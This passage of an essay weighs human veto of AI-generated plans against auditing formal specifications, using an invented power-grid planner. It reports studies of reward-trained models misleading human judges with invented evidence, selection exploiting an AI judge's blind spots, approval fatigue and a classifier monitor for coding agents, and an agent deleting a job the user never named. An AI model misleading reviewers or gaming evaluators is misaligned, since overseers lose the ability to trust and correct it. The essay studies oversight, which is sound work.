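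The first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could reduce it slightly and use the freed resource to increase an attribute in the objective, so the process would not have settled down. The theorem requires only competition for resources and a thorough search, so it holds even though the objective doesn't penalize the omitted attribute.

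An attribute's minimum might be tolerable, so the second theorem gives a condition under which the damage has no limit. Roughly, the condition is that states of the world far enough away in any direction are either impossible or bad for people. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at or above that level is closed and bounded.) If this holds and some omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the incomplete objective eventually brings people down to any given level of utility or below. Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition, because the AI gives up more and more for gains that matter less and less.

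The decline may come late. In one of the paper's examples, a recommender system optimises advertising revenue and engagement quality but ignores content diversity and community well-being, so people benefit at first and lose later. Reviewers could approve such a system after its first month without misjudging anything they saw.

A safety specification is a list of limits, so the theorems don't apply to it directly. But the grid's planner still optimises something within those limits, presumably cost, and it can sacrifice anything not included in either. If spreading the cuts fairly between streets takes extra switching, and nothing in the instructions rewards fairness, a thorough planner won't do it. The argument is weaker for omitted things that don't compete with cost, because making them worse doesn't reduce cost.

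A planner that pushes a neglected quantity to its extreme can help the reader, because its plans look extreme, like the one that cuts off the same street every evening. A less thorough planner might have cut off that street two evenings a week, and the reader might not have noticed. So better optimisation can raise the detection rate, but it also raises the loss from any plan the reader misses.

But the planner sacrifices omitted things whether or not a reader can see them in the plan. It might save money by always cutting off scattered farmhouses, which the plan lists only as feeders 4417 and 2093. Those cuts could be as extreme as the ones to the street, but the reader would have no reason to check them. If reviewers have already turned the visible problems into constraints, most of the remaining sacrifices will be in parts of the plan that nobody checks.

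Small mistakes other than omissions can also have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in a simple example, giving an AI even a slight reward for reaching an intermediate step can make it stay there and never pursue the goal. A grid planner with a bonus for keeping its batteries charged might keep them full during a blackout. A reader would probably catch this because it's obvious what the batteries are for.

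Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is for the AI to leave unchanged every attribute that its objective omits. Any improvement in the objective is then a real improvement for people, but it is hard to protect things that nobody has listed. The second is for people to revise the objective regularly. In the model, this works if the AI doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. If the AI may waste resources, it could destroy a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain, and people can guarantee no better result than switching it off immediately and gaining nothing. A veto that only stops plans resembles that off switch, so it is likely to be more useful if the objection also changes what the planner does next.

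### Plans chosen because reviewers approve them

The formula treats *p* and *d* as fixed. They stop being fixed once the approval of plans affects which plans the reader sees.

This can happen without any training. Suppose the planner may reword a rejected plan and submit it again, and the reader has a 60% chance of catching a bad plan on each submission, independently of the others. If the planner can submit a bad plan up to five times, the reader stops it only by rejecting all five versions, and the chance of that is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

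Choosing between drafts has a similar effect. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a coding experiment that generated several outputs and kept the one an AI judge scored highest. This selection exploited the judge's weaknesses even though it did not use the correct answers. The effect disappeared on that task when the judge had to write its own answer before seeing the candidate. A human reader could similarly sketch a sensible plan for the evening before opening the AI's. But as the paper's title suggests, such a judge still makes its own errors, so a reader who would have forgotten about ventilators would accept a plan that omitted them.

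Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that rewards a model for outputs people are likely to approve. They used it to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

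The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work more often. The share of wrong outputs that people failed to accept, which corresponds to the detection rate, fell in all three experiments:

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of similar answers | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
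| Programs, two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The reviewers worked as hard as before. They used the full three minutes for the answers both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs after the models were trained. But the trained models cited invented evidence more convincingly and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the reviewers' tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward made the outputs misleading, without anyone having to intend it.

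The figures can't be applied to grid plans, because the models had about seven billion parameters and are now old, the reviews were short, and no verifier had filtered the outputs. As an illustration, though, a drop from 59% to 35% would raise the grid's threshold from about £119,000 to £200,000.

Tired reviewers could make this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns of a feedback loop in which tired reviewers quickly approve fluent explanations, and training on those approvals produces more plans that tired reviewers would accept. Adding reviewers would help only if they had different weaknesses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that repeated optimisation against the same panel of evaluators can expose their shared blind spots.

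The operators might not notice any of this from their records. Suppose the reader always objects to six of the ten bad plans and never to the other four, and engineers then train the AI to avoid objections. The AI might replace the six with good plans, in which case *p* falls to 0.04% and the reader's judgement has made the grid safer. It might instead keep the six and describe them in ways the reader accepts, so that *p* stays at 0.1%. In both cases *d* falls to zero and the correct vetoes stop, so the records look the same even though the grid has four bad plans a year in the first case and ten in the second.

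The operators could prevent the second outcome by keeping the reader's verdicts out of the AI's training and out of the choice between drafts. They would then lose the first outcome too, and would still receive the same six bad plans every year. They would also have to avoid choosing their AI supplier by how rarely the reader objects, since a supplier that wants to keep the contract would have the same reason to produce plans that look good.

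## What coding agents show about approving steps and approving plans

The detection rate and false-veto rate in the grid example are invented. The closest real measurements come from software development, where people have approved a very large number of AI actions and have recently begun to stop. A *coding agent* is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer to complete a task. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, normally asked the user for permission before each action that could change something. It can also write a plan for the whole task and ask the user to approve it before starting.

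### Approving one command at a time

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The March article describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. The prompts can require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work.

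A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, though. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99.9% of them. Users' settings are better evidence that many had given up on the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

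A separate Anthropic study of how people use agents found that this habit grows with experience. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a repost of the main findings, describes experienced users as letting the agent run and intervening only when needed. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, new users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used the product at least 750 times. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had partly switched from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it worked. This suits programming, where people can usually undo a mistake, better than it would suit the grid, where an operator who interrupts a power cut after ten minutes may be too late for someone on a ventilator.

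In March, Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether to allow or block an action. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on most subscription plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, current versions of Claude Code start in auto mode for everyone who uses it interactively in a terminal or in VS Code, unless a setting changes this.

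### The dangerous-command test

Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

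The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often each caught something that the other let through, and the rest of the results follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column is the closest thing here to the detection rate among plans that have already passed a verifier. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. An operator who kept both checks would therefore have let through 110 dangerous commands instead of 116. The sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used,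 so a few that were hard for both to catch could account for the overlap. Still, Knight and Leveson found the same pattern in their students' programs.

Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor performance. Even early in a session, when they were fresh, they blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands. That fell to about 5% for commands that appeared after 50 or more prompts, though the drop may be partly because the testers who got that far tended to be the ones who click quickly.

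The setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have had the opposite effect. An engineer responsible for a live system might do much better. Anthropic sells Claude Code and commissioned the test while preparing to make auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be very useful.

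The company's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. The company had an AI model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own modes, and the flagged sessions weren't a random sample of the sessions in either mode.

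### Dangers that are not on the list

A classifier should be especially good at stopping clearly dangerous commands. This one's default instructions include more than twenty rules about what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, sending internal data outside the organisation and disabling logs. The equivalent on the grid would be a plan that overloads a power line, which the verifier would stop anyway. The 89% is therefore weak evidence about harms that nobody has listed, such as the harm to the people on ventilators.

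Besides checking actions against its list, the classifier checks whether the user authorised them, and it treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. In one incident, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent looked for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Deleting a job is often harmless, but the classifier would block this because the user never identified that job. A rule like this can prevent a harm it doesn't describe, as a more cautious world model could have done for the street.

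For the March article, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. All 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes harms that nobody noticed, and the miss rate for those could be much higher.

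The classifier has two advantages over a tired person. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its decisions. It also blocked only 0.4% of actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's employees. A mistaken block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and tries another approach.

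Anthropic nevertheless called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high, and in August it still advised users to review important changes to live systems themselves. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who verifies each action by hand when the agent is working on live infrastructure. Another engineer, at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' work before they go out. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, but their reasons make sense. They have kept human approval for actions that are hard to undo or that affect other people, and many of the grid's plans fit both descriptions.

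### Why people reject more plans than prompts

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Anthropic infers that people scrutinise plans more, and it is probably right. A prompt interrupts the user with one command, whose purpose may be unclear. A plan describes what the agent intends to do before the work starts, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. The 39% figure is also good evidence that people don't approve whatever an AI puts in front of them.

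Plan rejections are much weaker evidence that people would catch a dangerous plan. A user may reject a plan because the agent misunderstood the task, because they prefer a different software library, or because rejecting it is an easy way to ask for a better draft. The tasks being compared also differ, since users probably ask for plans when a job is large or unclear, which is when a first draft is most likely to be wrong.

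Taste and misunderstanding could therefore account for almost all of the 39%, and the detection rate could be close to zero. On the grid, a reader who rejected 39% of good plans would block about 3,900 of them a year. Measuring the detection rate would require repeating the dangerous-command test with the dangerous step hidden in a plan.

### Flawed plans that looked fine

One experiment did give people flawed plans, though the flaws were errors, not dangers. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) analysed how 248 people from the online research platform Prolific worked with an AI assistant on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant used GPT-3.5, now an old model, to write a plan for each task and then carry it out step by step. Three of the six plans were flawed.

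The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group could edit the plan, one could check and correct each step as the assistant carried it out, one could do both, and one could do neither. The researchers asked all participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

The 127 people who couldn't edit the plans all judged the same versions, so their answers are the easiest to interpret. On average, about 13% of them said they distrusted the plan, both for the three flawed plans and for the three correct ones. Their distrust was therefore almost no help in identifying the flawed plans, and was far less informative than the Belgian doctors' gut feelings.

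He et al. think the plans misled people because they looked plausible. All six had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant reported having "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants. Despite its flaw, the plan for the credit card bill led to the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so trusting it was not unreasonable. The plan for exchanging currency always failed without intervention, because it combined two transactions in one step and the software could perform only one action per step. A tutorial had explained this rule, but nothing in ordinary life would make such a step look wrong. The participants also lacked the long practice required for reliable intuition. The study is better evidence about how well newcomers find technical errors than about how well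 a grid operator would notice a street going dark every evening.

Letting people edit the plans did not reliably help. It raised the success rate for the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it lowered the average quality of all three correct plans. When nobody could correct the individual steps, the alarm-setting task succeeded 95% of the time with the original plan and 75% of the time when participants could edit it first.

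Checking the steps helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request when carrying it out. With the unedited plan, the success rate rose from 6% to 23% when participants could correct the steps. People can't catch this kind of failure by reading the plan. Someone who approved a sensible grid plan could still need to watch whether the control system was following it.

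In a more recent experiment, three Anthropic researchers asked 50 experienced data analysts to use Claude Code to assess a fictional advice programme for farmers. The researchers had secretly instructed each agent to favour one of two reasonable options at each of four points in the analysis. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, according to UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases*. Analysts who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's changed their choice in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*.

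Both options were reasonable, so the analysts who followed the agent were not making a mistake, and the study covered only one task. But the study suggests that someone who reads a plan and objects to it may drop the objection after discussing it with the planner. These analysts were trained to give reasons for their choices, and they still deferred to the agent more often than not. An operator who can say only that a plan looks wrong would have less basis for keeping the objection.

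### Twice the code and less review

Software teams also review code after it is written. A developer submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes, and colleagues can comment or object before it joins the shared code. They don't need to cite a rule, so this is a kind of informal veto, although it applies to finished work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked this kind of review at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI.

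The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The average active developer submitted 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

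The company coped mostly by having AI do the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention and gave little of it to the additional reviews, although someone can read carefully and still approve without comment. The cause seems to have been the volume of work more than a special trust in AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written by AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review.

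Data from other organisations give some support to this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public and other code repositories at 224 organisations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and that share hardly changed. For AI pull requests the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. The rate was lowest, below 30%, among "fleet operators", apparently people running many agents at once. But other people reviewed only about 50% of their work in early 2024, before agents were in use, so automation can't be the whole explanation.

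Less human review did not produce an obvious drop in quality at the company that doubled its output. The share of pull requests that developers merged into the shared code fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they can't rule out defects, incidents or code that will be harder to maintain. They caution that a steady merge rate is weaker evidence of quality when reviewers have become more lenient or software has replaced them, and that reversals count only the problems that somebody noticed and chose to fix by undoing a change.

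The grid example shows how much such a measure could miss. If the operators stopped reading plans, the number of bad plans that went ahead would rise from four to ten a year. Even if engineers later found and reversed every one, reversals would rise by only six in 10,000, an increase that would be hard to notice among reversals made for ordinary reasons. The plan for the street might never be reversed if nobody traced the harm back to it.

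## Whether people can judge a specification instead of a plan

The software company's reviewers ended up with about twice as much to read and gave most of the extra work little attention. People who review a specification can avoid this problem, because the specification doesn't get longer when the AI produces more plans.

### The case for reading the rules once

At £30 a review, reading all 10,000 grid plans costs £300,000 a year. If the AI issued 27,000 plans a day instead of 27, reading them would cost about £300 million a year. The operators could instead spend the same £300,000 on auditing the model and its three constraints. If £30 pays for half an hour, that buys 5,000 hours, or roughly three people working full-time for a year. The operators would have to revisit the audit when the grid changed, but not whenever the AI wrote another plan.

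Correcting the specification also stops more plans than rejecting the street plan, which stops only one. If an auditor adds a limit on how often any street can lose power, the verifier will reject every later plan that exceeds it, including plans for situations that no reader would ever sample.

One specification is used to check many plans, so if auditors overlook an omission in it, every plan that exploits the omission passes. Someone who reviews individual plans and overlooks a problem may notice it when a similar plan comes up later, but auditors may have no reason to reopen a specification they have already approved.

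The case therefore depends on how well people can read specifications. Ammann hopes a small team will be able to reliably audit the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents, but she says her programme wants people to develop the tools for this.

### Why not cut out the middleman?

A commenter on davidad's 2022 post argued that nobody has a formal specification in their head, so people would need some informal process to convince themselves that a proposed one led to good results. Specifications also tend to be large, the commenter said, and people are bad at evaluating formal statements of even a few hundred lines. The commenter asked why people shouldn't "cut out the middleman" and use their informal ways of judging whether a plan is good.

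In reply, davidad called human judgement "buggy and inconsistent", meaning that people disagree with each other and with themselves, and judge equivalent scenarios differently. He thought that asking them to evaluate plans would be even worse than asking them to evaluate outcomes. The specification he proposed would be a conservative property that limits some of the worst outcomes and guarantees a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living. It would not formalise everything people want. He compared it to the law, where increasingly formal bright lines seem to him to have done a lot to reduce bad things.

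He gave three reasons to hope that people could cope with the difficulty of reading formal text. The best formal descriptions might be surprisingly compact. People can also share the work of checking an enormous formal text, as they do at Google, where at least three people have reviewed each of the several billion lines in the codebase. AI assistants could help too, although he warned that reading their output is no substitute for understanding the formal text.

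His complaint about inconsistency is fair, as Goldberg's formulas showed. But auditors also use informal judgement to decide whether a specification is acceptable, so the design doesn't remove the problem. It makes the problem more manageable, because many people can study and debate the same text at leisure, which they couldn't do for 27 plans a day.

The comparisons are weaker. Laws come with judges, who can supply some of what Aristotle called equity when a rule produces an absurd result. Google's programmers can run their code, and users complain when it fails, but a limit on a rare kind of injury may go untested for years. AI assistants have improved enormously since 2022, but even a perfect English translation of the grid's three constraints would leave out ventilators, because the constraints don't mention them.

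davidad had a further idea for keeping the model readable. AI would learn more about the world than people could understand, and the designers would throw away the parts that people couldn't follow. He thought this was probably feasible for world models, though not for policies. It would make an audit easier, but the proof would then take no account of whatever the designers had thrown away.

### Capture the flag

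*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people can judge a specification in a very simple world. STL stands for *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for stating what must be true at which times. The 62 participants were mostly members of the public, and 13 of them were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques engineers use to specify and verify systems.

The participants judged specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue player had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. For each question, participants saw a starting map and a specification that blue's plan had to satisfy. They chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies the specification wins, some plans that satisfy it lose, or no plan can satisfy it. Everyone answered 30 questions and earned more for correct answers.

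An invented item shows what makes this hard. Suppose that the specification has three conditions:

- Blue reaches the flag by step 15.
- Blue is home by step 30.
- Blue stays away from every red player up to step 15.

The specification does not guarantee a win, because its third condition stops applying at step 15 and blue could run into a red player on the way back. A reader may think it does, since it is easy to picture blue slipping past the red players, taking the flag and walking home.

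Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. But half of the specifications in the pool guaranteed a win, so someone who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50%.

Participants were right more often than wrong when a specification guaranteed a win, but the reverse was true when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In a safety audit, failing to notice that a specification allows a loss is the worse error, because it means missing a specification gap.

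Unfamiliar symbols can't explain most of this. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Length made no significant difference either, although all the specifications were short (17 to 49 symbols).

Participants were only very slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were highly confident, and their confidence didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. An operator therefore couldn't find the weak points in an audit by asking the auditors how sure they were.

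Siu and colleagues also looked for contrary evidence. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could easily interpret specifications in temporal logic, but none had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

The experiment probably understates what professional auditors could do. Most participants were new to temporal logic, all were new to the game, and they worked alone. Real auditors would have colleagues, software and much more time. But real specifications are far longer, and real intentions are much less clear than the rules of capture the flag. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures directly to the checking of real robots.

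### What readers add to a formula

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at the mistakes people make with *linear temporal logic*, a related language. They began their study after two of them heard a roboticist introduce the logic at a research talk. The introduction contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience had noticed, though some of the audience knew the logic.

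They asked students on an advanced logic course, and researchers who had used the logic before, to translate short formulas into English. The researchers got 15% wrong, and two groups of students got 23% and 24% wrong. (All three groups made about twice as many errors when translating English into formulas.) One of the formulas described a panel of coloured lights:

G(Red ⇒ X(not Red) and X(X(Red)))

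G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so the formula requires that whenever the red light is on, it is off one step later and on again two steps later. Eight answers said that the red light blinks forever. But a red light that never comes on also satisfies the formula, because the requirement applies only when the light is on. An engineer who wanted a blinking warning light could approve this formula and get a light that stays dark.

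Several students and researchers also read formulas as if they began with "always" when they didn't. A formula without G ("always") at the front applies only to the first step. Suppose a constraint on the grid is "if this street loses power, it has power again three hours later", with no "always" in front. It covers only a cut in the first hour. A reader who adds "always" will think it covers later cuts too, but the verifier doesn't enforce that.

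Both mistakes resemble what the capture-the-flag players seem to have done. The reader imagines the behaviour the author probably had in mind, finds that it fits the formula, and doesn't look for other behaviour that also fits. This habit is useful in conversation, where people constantly leave out words that the listener can supply, but a verifier applies the formula exactly as written.

Greenman and colleagues thought people might have avoided the blinking-light mistake if they had also been asked for one sequence that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't.

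### Making readers work through examples

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried something similar in *STL*, a follow-up to the capture-the-flag study. They thought the problem deserved attention partly because Nancy Leveson, co-author of the experiment with 27 programs, had written that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from errors in carrying them out.

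The 55 participants had to decide whether a specification would always make blue win a slightly simpler game, in which it only had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming too close to a red player. This time they could answer only yes or no. Some participants just answered, while others first had to construct trajectories on the map. To approve a specification, they needed three trajectories that met it and in which blue won. To reject it, they needed one that met it and in which blue lost. Half of this second group also had software that told them whether each trajectory met the specification.

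| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Built trajectories | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Built trajectories, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The three groups' scores did not differ significantly, though all were better than the 50% expected from guessing. The extra work roughly doubled the time people spent but improved accuracy little or not at all. Scores were higher than in 2023, perhaps largely because people had fewer answers to choose from.

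Hurley and colleagues did not find the bias towards approval reported earlier. In their data, whether a specification was safe had no significant effect on how often people judged it correctly. Siu and colleagues did find a broadly similar pattern to the earlier bias when they reanalysed answers from the study of linear temporal logic. The bias therefore has some other support, but it is less certain than the finding that people make many mistakes.

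The trajectories suggest why the exercise didn't help more. When a specification allowed blue to lose, people who wrongly approved it were more likely than people who correctly rejected it to have supplied trajectories that met it. They understood the conditions well enough to construct plans that followed them, but they constructed winning plans, and three winning plans don't show whether a losing plan could also meet the specification.

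One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. The participant checked whether the robot could run out of time only if it had no way of being caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, and testing whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants are better at it. The training might need more than one session to work. Software can help by showing examples of what a formula allows, and *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that even its authors, who have backgrounds in logic, found such a tool useful.

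### Judging one plan and judging all of them

A reader can reject a plan after noticing one thing wrong with it, but to reject a specification, they have to come up with a bad plan that it allows. To approve the specification with good reason, they have to be satisfied that no such plan exists.

This is very hard to do by imagining examples because there are so many possibilities. Suppose a district has 200 streets and the grid's limit on unserved energy allows one of them to lose power each evening. Over a week there are 200⁷ ways to choose the streets, or about 13 quadrillion. The same street goes dark every evening in only 200 of these, or one in 64 trillion. An auditor who pictures a few ordinary weeks will almost certainly not think of one, but a planner that saves money by switching as little as possible may choose one straight away.

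The auditor could still find this problem by asking a hostile question, as the participant with the suicidal robot did. Here, the question would be how unevenly the cuts could fall while the total stayed under the limit. The model includes streets, so the auditor can work out the answer and add a constraint.

Ventilators are harder for a reviewer to catch because the model doesn't include them. The page has a constraint on injuries, with a definition and a very small number, and it looks complete. A plan that names the street can remind a reader of the people who live there, but the words "unserved energy" are much less likely to.

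*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method based on the idea that single cases are easier to judge than formulas. The user only has to label individual sequences of events as acceptable or unacceptable, and software discards every candidate formula that disagrees with the labels. The method depends on people being able to recognise bad behaviour even if they can't write or check a formula.

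Some indirect evidence supports the idea. Greenman and colleagues also asked participants whether particular sequences satisfied particular formulas. About 11% of those answers showed one of the misconceptions the researchers were tracking, which is lower than the error rates for translating formulas into English. But people can get a yes-or-no question right by luck, and the participants were judging whether a sequence matched a formula, not whether it was acceptable.

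None of these experiments reproduces the street case. The capture-the-flag players had the whole map and all the rules, so they could in principle have worked out every answer. Their scores measure how well people see the consequences of what a specification contains. Noticing what it leaves out takes different knowledge, and people who are bad at logic may be good at it. If somebody thought to invite a district nurse, the nurse might read a plain list of what the model counts as an injury and ask about home medical equipment within minutes. Finding the missing variable this way would take much less work than having the nurse read 10,000 plans.

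### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Some mathematicians already review the statement of a theorem instead of its proof. People or AI systems write the proof in *Lean*, a programming language that lets software check each step. If Lean accepts the proof, a mathematician who trusts the checker only has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one.

AI systems now produce such proofs before anybody understands them. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how two AI systems, operated by one person, resolved a question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The systems produced a proof in Lean, which Sothanaphan then translated into ordinary mathematics for people to read.

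Another of Erdős's questions, Problem 124, shows how the formal statement can go wrong. *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), posted to a forum of Lean users on 30 November 2025, reported that Harmonic's AI system Aristotle had solved the problem unaided. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was right before everyone got excited.

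Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, answered a few hours later that the proof was correct and settled a question Erdős had asked in print. But Erdős had asked two versions of the question. The AI had solved the fairly easy one, which appeared in two little-known collections in 1997, and the proof did not appear to apply to the harder version in the original 1996 paper. Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the problem in 1997, though he called this speculation.

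In a comment quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, the mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had omitted a key condition, and that without it the problem followed from a known result. Nobody had noticed the omission until Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, gave the problem to Aristotle, which solved the weaker version within hours.

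The fault was already in Erdős's English wording. Alexeev believed the formal version faithfully expressed what the website said, or something slightly stronger, so comparing the two would not have exposed the fault. A reviewer had to know what the problem was supposed to be. An auditor would likewise need to know what the grid's injury constraint was supposed to cover if the policy document used to check it also left out ventilators.

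Bloom doubted that anyone had seriously tried to solve the problem in those 28 years, so this case is closer to a specification that people approved and then left alone than to one that many experts studied without noticing the flaw. People found the omission when they looked at what a system had done in trying hard to satisfy the statement.

Mathematicians have since become more systematic. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave AI systems 68 conjectures to prove or disprove in Lean, all still open in August 2026. Most of the formal statements came from a public library, and where it offered several versions, Bloom chose the one that best represented the problem. Software translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom checked each against the original. Nobody then had to check the AI systems' proofs by hand, because a program accepted a proof only if its theorem, and every definition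 the theorem depended on, was identical to the approved version.

Without the rule about definitions, an AI could redefine a term to make the theorem trivially true. On the grid, an auditor who approved the limit on injuries would also have to approve the definition of "injured" and make sure nobody changed it afterwards.

Letting people skip the details when an expert has checked the statement seems to work well. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, disproved a conjecture that Erdős first posed in 1931, and Adamczewski and Bloom are confident that the proof is correct even though mathematicians have not yet properly "digested" it. This is about the best evidence available that skipping the details is safe in such cases.

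But even in mathematics, wording can be ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI system worked on a problem about the "density" of sets of numbers. The word had three possible formal meanings. The claim was false under one, true under another, and remains open under the third. "Injury" and "acceptable risk" will probably be harder to define precisely than "density".

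Mathematicians also benefit from short statements and a large shared library of definitions, and a misstated problem hurts nobody. Unlike the grid's modellers, who had no warning about ventilators, mathematicians can often easily see a gap in their library. For example, Buzzard pointed out that Lean's library defined neither of the two quantities in a famous conjecture about elliptic curves, so nobody could use the library to state the conjecture without defining them first.

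Mathematicians are also suspicious of unexpectedly short proofs. On the morning of the announcement, Buzzard remarked on how short the proof of Problem 124 was, before Bloom had explained why. An unexpectedly cheap grid plan might be a similar warning, but only if someone looked at how it saved the money.

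## Random audits of verified plans

Someone who has approved a specification may never look at how a particular plan saves money. The operators can still have people read a small random selection of the verified plans (the *audit sample*). Suppose the grid's audit sample contains 200 of the year's 10,000 plans, or about four a week.

ARIA intended the sample trajectories in its user interface for this kind of "spot/sense-checking". Spot checks take little effort, but 200 of them stop very few bad plans, so most of their value has to come from what the operators learn.

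### How a plan reaches the reader

Once the verifier passes a plan, nobody can change it. A public random source then determines whether the operators must hold it for reading. If so, a reviewer judges the plan without seeing the proof, and the verdict updates a running estimate of *p*, the share of verified plans that fall in the specification gap.

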